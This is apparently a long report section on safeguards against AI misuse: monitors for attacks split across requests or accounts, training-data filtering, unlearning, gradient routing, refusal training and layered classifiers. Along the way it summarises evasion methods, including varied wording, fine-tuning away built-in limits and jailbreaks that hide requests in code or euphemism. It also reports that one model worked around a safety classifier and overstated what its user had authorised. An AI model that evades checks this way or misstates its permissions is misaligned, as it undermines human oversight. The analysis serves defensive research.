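Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much this helps. They took 582 harmful tasks that other researchers had each split into three to thirteen requests, and a similar number of harmless tasks. An AI model acted as the agent carrying out the requests and simulated the agent's tools. The researchers also made a second version of the harmful conversations with harmless requests mixed in. Each monitor was a language model that scored how suspicious the conversation was as it progressed, and the researchers set its threshold to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

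A monitor that read one message at a time caught 78% of the split tasks, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. The first monitor could catch that many because many of the parts, or the agent's responses to them, revealed the attack. In many conversations the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end. A more careful attacker might leave fewer such signs, and the researchers warn that their results don't show how well the monitors would work against one.

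A 10% false positive rate is also a serious drawback. If one conversation in 1,000 came from an attacker, as in the earlier example, the monitor would flag about 100 honest conversations for each attacker it caught. A provider's staff could not read them all, and blocking them automatically would bring back much of the over-blocking that Anthropic spent the summer removing.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. Ideally, the flag would come after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent completed the task. Even at its best setting for timing, the monitor that caught 96% flagged within that window in only 17% of cases, and the best monitor did so in about half. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no harm in itself. An early flag stops the attack, but it rests on thin evidence, and an honest user might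 make the same preparations. The monitors also often flagged conversations where the agent had refused the harmful step as soon as it came up. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations.

Attackers can also hide the harmful parts among harmless requests. A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests will miss the earlier ones. In their 2025 tests, Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from all of that user's conversations, and had a language model judge them together. They measured how often a monitor ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one; guessing would score 50%. With the larger of their two monitoring models, the score rose from 71% when judging single requests to 86% when judging users. The method adds little work for the provider, which stores a short list and runs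 one more model call per request. But adding enough harmless requests still increased false positives.

Monitors of this kind also help against jailbreaks that build up over several messages. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that one such monitor cut the success of these attacks by 51.2%. This is weaker evidence that monitors help against decomposition, because a jailbreak is meant to produce one forbidden answer, which an output filter might catch.

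### When the parts go to different accounts or providers

All of these monitors depend on the provider knowing which requests belong together. In 2026 experiments by Brown and colleagues, an ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack split up within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

Their own monitor compares requests from all accounts. It converts each request into a list of numbers that represents the request's meaning, then groups similar requests. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The researchers tested this by hiding attacks in simulated traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any request in it, which is probably why the ordinary monitor did much better than 20% in this test.

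| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model reads only the rare suspicious groups. However, both monitors caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic to search, and a large provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The method also depends on the parts of an attack resembling one another. Six testers attacked it for two months and found that using different vocabulary could spread an attack across several groups. The researchers then changed the monitor to search related groups together, but they say a determined attacker can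 still hide evidence.

Sun and colleagues proved a limit on what any such monitor can do. Three accounts that each ask for one part of a harmful task may belong to three strangers with honest reasons, or to one attacker. If everything the provider can record is the same in both cases, any rule will make the same decisions in both, so it must either let the attacker finish or refuse an honest stranger. Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because the provider needs to know who will end up with the answers.

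For an attacker who makes one attempt at each part, the proof gives the lowest success rate that an ideal monitor can achieve:

attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*

Here *D* is the number of honest requests the provider would have to block to stop every task, because they ask for the same parts as the attackers' requests, and *B* is the number it is willing to block. In a test with 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests, *D* was 1,998, or 17.5% of them. If the provider were willing to block only 1% of all honest requests, *B* would be about 114, and attackers would succeed about 94% of the time.

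Real monitors did slightly worse. Sun and colleagues tested eight that a provider could deploy, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best monitor within those limits let 98% of attacks succeed. *TwinGate* (2026), a defence that links related requests without using account data, blocked nothing at the setting that met both limits. At settings that met only the 1% limit, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. Two of the study's researchers had helped build TwinGate, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

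The study also tested a monitor with an unfair advantage, an exact record of which part each request supplied. With a single record covering all users, the monitor stopped every attack but blocked 22% of honest requests for the same parts. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no honest requests but stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new account for every part.

The provider's position is much better if honest users keep returning through accounts it recognises while attackers arrive through new ones. In the most favourable case, an ideal monitor could stop every first attempt while blocking only 0.8% of honest requests for the same parts. This advantage shrinks when attackers retry. If the provider keeps to a 1% limit, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen. These percentages come from programming exercises and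 constructed traffic and would differ on a real service, but they show why it matters whether an attacker can easily get new accounts and retry. Sun and colleagues suggest making this harder through reliable links between accounts, payment and rate limits.

None of these measures helps with parts that the attacker sends to another company, since the first company has no record of them. Companies could pool their records of suspicious requests, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy, but the pooled records would still miss any step that the attacker runs on an open-weight model at home. A provider can refuse the part that only its own model does well, but in the test by Jones and colleagues that part was a sound, working program, which honest programmers ask for every day.

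## Placing limits inside the model, including models anyone can download

An attacker who runs part of a task on a model on their own computer avoids all of the provider's account checks, classifiers and monitors. Only limits built into the model's weights still apply. A developer can build them in by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, erasing it from the finished model, confining it to removable parts, or training the model to withhold it.

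### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. If the collection contains no virology papers, the model should learn little virology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leaving out such text works and how easily an attacker can reverse the effect.

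Their filter started from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. A language model picked out key terms from these, such as "pathogen", and software searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents did not, so they were kept. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier decided which of the rest to remove. Because the word search takes so little computing power, filtering needed less than 1% of what training used.

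The researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search found, about 8% of the main training set. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the classifier was set to catch 98% of the target documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were real targets. The library filters of 2002 similarly blocked harmless health pages. Users of a filtered model never see a block, but the model may know less about harmless subjects that share a vocabulary with dangerous ones.

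O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, with and without the filter. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To measure what the filter had kept out, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that overlaps with weapons work but is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer separately.

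On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though some methods applied after training reduced those scores more than filtering did. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a small, chosen set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models that relied on the best methods applied after training. One of those methods was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but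 it left the filter's effect intact.

The filter offered little protection when the prompt contained the information. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no defence worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

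O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper for a model could also read it, so the model adds little uplift. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a beginner who has the paper and can't follow it, because a good model can explain the method and find mistakes. The researchers also suggest that a provider that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by letting the model consult a database of dual-use material only when it is working for a trusted user.

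Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning also costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that as about enough to restore the lost knowledge. They estimate that one run takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end chip, which comes to $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable texts and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting actually dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody has yet established how good the collection would have to be.

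Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, and filtering barely worsened predictions for the influenza family. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Those sequences came from a public database, so obtaining them would not delay an attacker.

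A more precise filter can reduce the damage to neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbour to preserve. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the models lost less biology than they did when whole documents were removed. Token filtering also had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one 30th.

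Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, contrary to some researchers' worry that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. The worry may still apply to general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harm.

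Filtering can't take account of who is asking, because the developer does it before the model has any users. One WMDP-Bio sample question is about viral vectors, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. If filtering keeps a model from answering that question, the model is less useful to gene therapists.

### Erasing knowledge after training

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to suppress its knowledge of a subject. It costs far less than training a new model, and developers can use it when they discover a danger late. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representation of a subject such as virology towards a random one and is meant to leave its representations of other subjects largely unchanged.

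Most of the knowledge seems to survive unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes systematic attacks on unlearned models that showed that unlearning, like refusal training, mainly hides knowledge. A little fine-tuning brings it back. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens to undo the unlearning method RMU in a small model trained on Wikipedia, compared with 85 to 92 million to undo data filtering. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more robust method but warns developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee.

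A developer can also suppress a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. "Loss" measures how unlikely the model considers the correct answer, so a larger rise means less knowledge. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

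| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Rise in loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Before any attack, RMU appears to protect best, but it did the most damage to biology and took little text to undo. Suppression during training took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and cost only slightly more biology. Still, 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or perhaps fifteen long books. (The 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* test aren't comparable, since those models were larger and had to answer questions about biological threats.)

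An unlearned model has the same limits for every user. A provider could keep the original model for verified customers, but it would then have to run two models.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Gradient routing controls which weights a piece of text may change during training. It tries to confine virology knowledge to a separate part of the model that a provider could lock. *Gradient Routing* (2024) reports an early test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers chose 20 tokens, including those for "virus" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them into a small reserved set of weights, which they then deleted. Even after some retraining on virology, the model's loss had risen by 0.182 on text related to biological threats and by only 0.032 on general text.

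Gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. Shilov and colleagues used an improved version to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology knowledge, it preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did, though it made training about 6% less efficient. Reversing the removal took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for their strictest filter.

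Roland and colleagues used the idea to offer different abilities to different users after a single training run. Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to an ordinary model. One experiment used four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A virology text always trained the virology module, and about half the time it also trained the shared weights. The provider switches on only the modules each user is allowed to use. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and training them all together takes about as much computing as training one ordinary model.

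Roland and colleagues measured what remained after switching a module off by comparing the model with an ordinary one partway through its training. When half the training texts had no subject label, GRAM did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. With data filtering, the figure was 85%. GRAM removed more than filtering did, but a model 60% of the way through its training has already learned a lot.

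GRAM comes closer to Lampson's matrix than any other model-level method, because the provider can grant or deny each module separately. Something outside the model still has to establish who the user is. The modules also don't distinguish between purposes, so a vaccine researcher who has the virology module also has whatever dangerous knowledge it contains. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible where useful and harmful abilities overlap closely. They tested only models of up to 5 billion parameters, and don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

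### Training the model to refuse or to answer in part

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes what the model does with it. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes preparing a model for this by putting a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during training, so that the model keeps the knowledge but learns which parts call for a refusal. Honest scientists lose less than they would through filtering. However, anyone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can still get at the knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo such safeguards.

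A refusal can also depend on small differences in wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model. When a request for the electrical specifications for igniting a firework composition at a distance was phrased as an engineering calculation, o3 answered in full. It refused when the request began by asking how to light the composition, although the information sought was the same.

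OpenAI's alternative, which it calls safe-completion, judges the answer instead of the request. In training, an automated grader gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose a detailed answer to the firework question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to professional standards might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, withheld the specifications and suggested the manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems.

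To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

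The difference between OpenAI's products was larger. Of the unsafe answers that GPT-5 gave to the biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the training method may account for only part of the difference. OpenAI wrote the rules and built the automated graders, so the human reviewers, who did not see the rules, are a useful check. They also preferred the safe-completion answers.

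Safe-completion sets one level of detail for everyone, based on whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a licensed pyrotechnician who needs the numbers still doesn't get them. Intent matters mainly when the user states a harmful one, in which case the model should refuse even general information.

### Why a stated purpose proves little

Training can teach a model to respond differently to a user who writes "I work on vaccines", but not to tell whether the claim is true. Attackers will make the same claim if it gets them a fuller answer. If the model ignores the claim, real researchers gain nothing by telling the truth.

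Recent models still accept some claims of authorisation that they can't verify. Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, and also cooperates somewhat more readily with misuse. Believing these claims isn't always a mistake, since most people who say they have permission to test a company's network probably do. A model that insisted on proof would be of little use to them, because it couldn't check what they offered.

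A model can also misstate what it has been authorised to do. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A company that lets a model act on its behalf therefore shouldn't treat the model's claim to have permission as evidence that it does.

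Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so Anthropic has to use safeguards outside the weights to distinguish between the public and approved laboratories. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better when it read safety instructions before a conversation on the Claude website. A provider could use the same channel to tell the model about a credential the provider has checked. The model would then have better information than the user's word, but the check would still happen outside the model.

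### Whether safety can belong to a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad purposes. Whether an answer does harm depends on its context, including who receives it and what they do next. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise companies and policymakers for assuming otherwise, for example by looking for a threshold of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

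In two experiments, anyone who examined only the model would have underestimated what an attacker could do. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus wrote sound programs and a weaker model added security flaws to them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had little knowledge of biological threats, but they could use such information once someone pasted in an abstract.

But the title claims more than the argument supports. Harm depends on context, but a lack of knowledge can be a property of the weights, because a model that never learned a laboratory technique can't explain it from memory to anyone. General-purpose machines can also have narrow limits built in. Many colour photocopiers detect banknotes and won't copy them, though no manufacturer could build a copier that recognises every illegal document. This works because banknotes are easy to recognise and very few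 people have an honest reason to copy them. Built-in limits on a model make most sense for knowledge that meets the same two conditions, and much of dual-use biology meets neither.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), takes this middle position. Some measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule in either direction doesn't help. Open-weight models are the best argument for working on the model itself, because only the limits in the weights come with a download. However, fine-tuning can remove those limits, and at the estimated $50 and $80, the computing cost will probably deter hardly anyone. The remaining protection comes from the difficulty of finding the right texts and using them competently.

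This suggests that a provider that keeps its weights private should put few limits in the model and rely more on measures that can vary between users. Filtering can still serve as a backup, because a model that lacks the knowledge has less to reveal if a jailbreak gets past the classifiers. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards outside the model.

### What remains after the weights are public

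Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer doesn't sign in, so there is no account to suspend. There is also no classifier to screen requests, no fallback model and no usage monitoring. A company that offers an open-weight model online can add all of these controls, but an attacker can go to another company or run the model at home. Refusal training does come with the download and will stop people who don't try to remove it.

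Because nobody can recall the weights, the decision to release matters more for these models than for others. Before release, a developer can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure what it can then do. It can also publish a limited version and keep the full one behind its own safeguards. With GRAM, it could delete the dangerous modules before publication. Filtering training data is already the usual safeguard for biological models. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Researchers have since shown that fine-tuning on the missing genomes improves some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities.

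Restrictions on a leading closed model keep an ability out of reach only until an open-weight model acquires it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that lag at six to twelve months. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues wrote of "a few months". These are broad estimates, and the lag in biology may differ from the lag in general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests the lag can be short. According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), the Chinese company's model ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot released its weights on 27 July 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5. If open-weight models follow as closely in biology, blocking a request on a closed model delays a determined attacker by months.

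Such a delay is most valuable if others use it to strengthen controls outside AI. In its brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum stresses that society needs its own measures alongside technical safeguards on models. One example is DNA-synthesis screening. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually order the DNA from a specialist company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The company can do this whichever model the customer used, and even if they used none. It also has payment details and a delivery address, so it has more information about the customer than a model has about its user.

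Screening has some of the same weaknesses as chatbot safeguards. A customer can use decomposition, splitting a dangerous sequence into short pieces and ordering them from several companies. A list of known sequences may miss a new design, and screening helps only if suppliers do it. It also doesn't stop someone from collecting a pathogen from nature or carrying out a cyberattack. The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is to repair software flaws before attackers find them.

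### The American dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 set off a political argument in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published an open letter opposing restrictions, which they warned could harm competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, notes that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI was not on that list, although *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) counted it among the supporters four days later. The same article quotes Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, as saying that a ban would be "an existential threat" to hundreds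 of firms that use open models.

Some in the industry blamed Anthropic for pushing the government towards restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he said such models carry risks because it is difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all models, open or closed, and measures to slow China's AI development. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

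Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Restrictions on open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones, while chipmakers and firms that build on open models gain from their spread. The evidence supports Amodei on the technical point, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a stranger's computer, and the limits inside it are easy to remove. The accessibility and adaptability that the letter's supporters praised in open systems also help attackers.

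Even so, an American ban on using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse. Like a category blocklist, it would mostly stop legitimate users, because law-abiding companies would comply while an attacker could keep an existing copy or download one from abroad. Testing before release is better timed, since the developer can still change or withhold the model, but the United States can't easily impose it on a company that publishes its weights in China.

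By mid-October, the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that combined bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight developers.

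## Placing limits around the model: classifiers and fallbacks

A provider that keeps its weights private can put a classifier between the model and its users. The classifier checks every request, and nearly all requests are harmless, so even a very low error rate produces many false alarms. The provider's response to a flagged request therefore matters almost as much as the classifier's accuracy.

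### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built its first classifiers of this kind:

1. Staff write a constitution, which lists restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
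2. A language model without safety training writes requests for the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and inserts them into known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks. The classifier can then learn to recognise the same request in French or inside a role-play.
4. The developers fine-tune a language model on all of this, plus a pool of ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors.
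5. They choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks.

The 2025 design used two classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer. As the model wrote the answer, the second classifier estimated after every token how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful questions in a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it in total. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One appeared to, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after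 the classifier had triggered.

However, the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the Claude website, so Anthropic could not have released it. An improved version with a constitution for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. The thousands of hours of testing used the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

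Anthropic first released a model with these classifiers in May 2025. It limited them to a narrow class of weapons information and did not try to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

### Choosing a threshold and a safety margin

A lower threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more honest users. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many honest users they were willing to block, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. In one collection of real chatbot conversations, for example, the classifiers could wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of those with several messages.

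Better training can reduce both kinds of error. When the researchers applied their improved method to the prototype's original constitution, refusals fell from about 44% to 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded in automated tests. The improvements included a much longer list of permitted content, which helped the classifier learn what not to block.

A provider creates a safety margin, like the one in Fable 5's biology classifier, by lowering the score above which requests are blocked. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and requests for real attack tools usually score above 80. If the provider blocks only requests that score above 80, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score from 85 to 75 succeeds. Blocking everything above 50 stops that jailbreak, but it also blocks every honest request that scores between 50 and 80.

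Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Fable 5 a much larger margin for cybersecurity than any earlier model. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so they unlock material in the margin and nothing worse. The margin can also grow after an incident. When Anthropic retrained the classifier to stop a bypass reported in June, the classifier began to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

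### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flagged request in 1,050 is malicious. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for even half of the alarms to be true.

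A second check on the flagged requests helps much more than a small improvement to the first. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Still flagged after the second | about 90 | about 1,000 |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms and misses about five more malicious requests. About one in 12 of the remaining 1,090 alarms is true. The second check reads only 0.1% of the traffic, so it can be slow and expensive. If each reviewer could read 50 cases a day, the provider would need about 22 reviewers for the final list, compared with about 2,000 for the first.

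The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the word "toxin", the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

Even after two checks, 11 of every 12 flagged requests are harmless. Closing the account behind each one would shut out about 1,000 honest users a day, so the provider needs a response that does little harm when a flag is wrong. This report earlier put the cost to an honest user at $100 for a wrongful refusal and $20 for a fallback. At those rates, refusing everything the first check flags costs honest users $10 million a day. Adding the second check reduces this to $100,000, and then replacing refusals with fallbacks reduces it to $20,000.

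### Checking in two stages

Anthropic's newer system works this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a question through a computer program and told the model to put them together, which got past the classifier that checked requests. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless when a classifier checked it without the request.

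Tricks like these make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. But these two results differ enough to suggest that attackers could find tricks that reduce the score less.

The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found about half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt as with the older pair of classifiers, but the new one cost 50% more to run. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it.

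In the final version, the first check is a probe, which uses calculations the model has already made. For one pair of open-weight models, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would be less likely to stop an answer. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

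final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, so combining them helped more.

For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. On a service with 100 million requests a day, those rates would mean 5.5 million second checks and 50,000 refusals daily.

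Suppose running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. An earlier two-stage version used a first classifier that took a third as much and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, or an eighth as much as the earlier version. Compared with the first exchange classifier, compute fell about 40-fold, partly because the newer classifier itself took less compute to run.

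| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The cost saving is well supported, but the security ranking is less so, because one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts and two in 226,000 are too few to show which system is stronger. Paid testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme later found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

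The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But in the paper's own tests, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the new design.

OpenAI described a two-stage design in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a lightweight filter first screens for high-harm topics, and a more compute-intensive classifier runs only when the filter finds one. They contrast this with their own first stage, which screens for jailbreak attempts. The difference is smaller in Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, where a probe forwards any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity, according to the model's system card.

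A topic rule does far less harm as a first stage than as a blocklist. If it flags a student's question about toxins, the question goes to a second check instead of being refused. The first stage has to be broad, because any question it misses never reaches the second stage.

### What to do with a flagged request

| Response | Effect on an honest user | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Gets no answer | Gets no answer, but knows to reword the request |
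| Fall back to a weaker model | Gets a poorer answer | Gets only the weaker model's help |
| Answer and keep a record | Gets a full answer, with less privacy | Gets full help, but risks discovery later |
| Ask for verification | Waits, and may not qualify | Must pass the check or use someone else's account |
| Deliver only a finished result | Gets the result, but can't direct the model | Has little chance to steer the model |

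Anthropic usually chose the fallback for Fable 5. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

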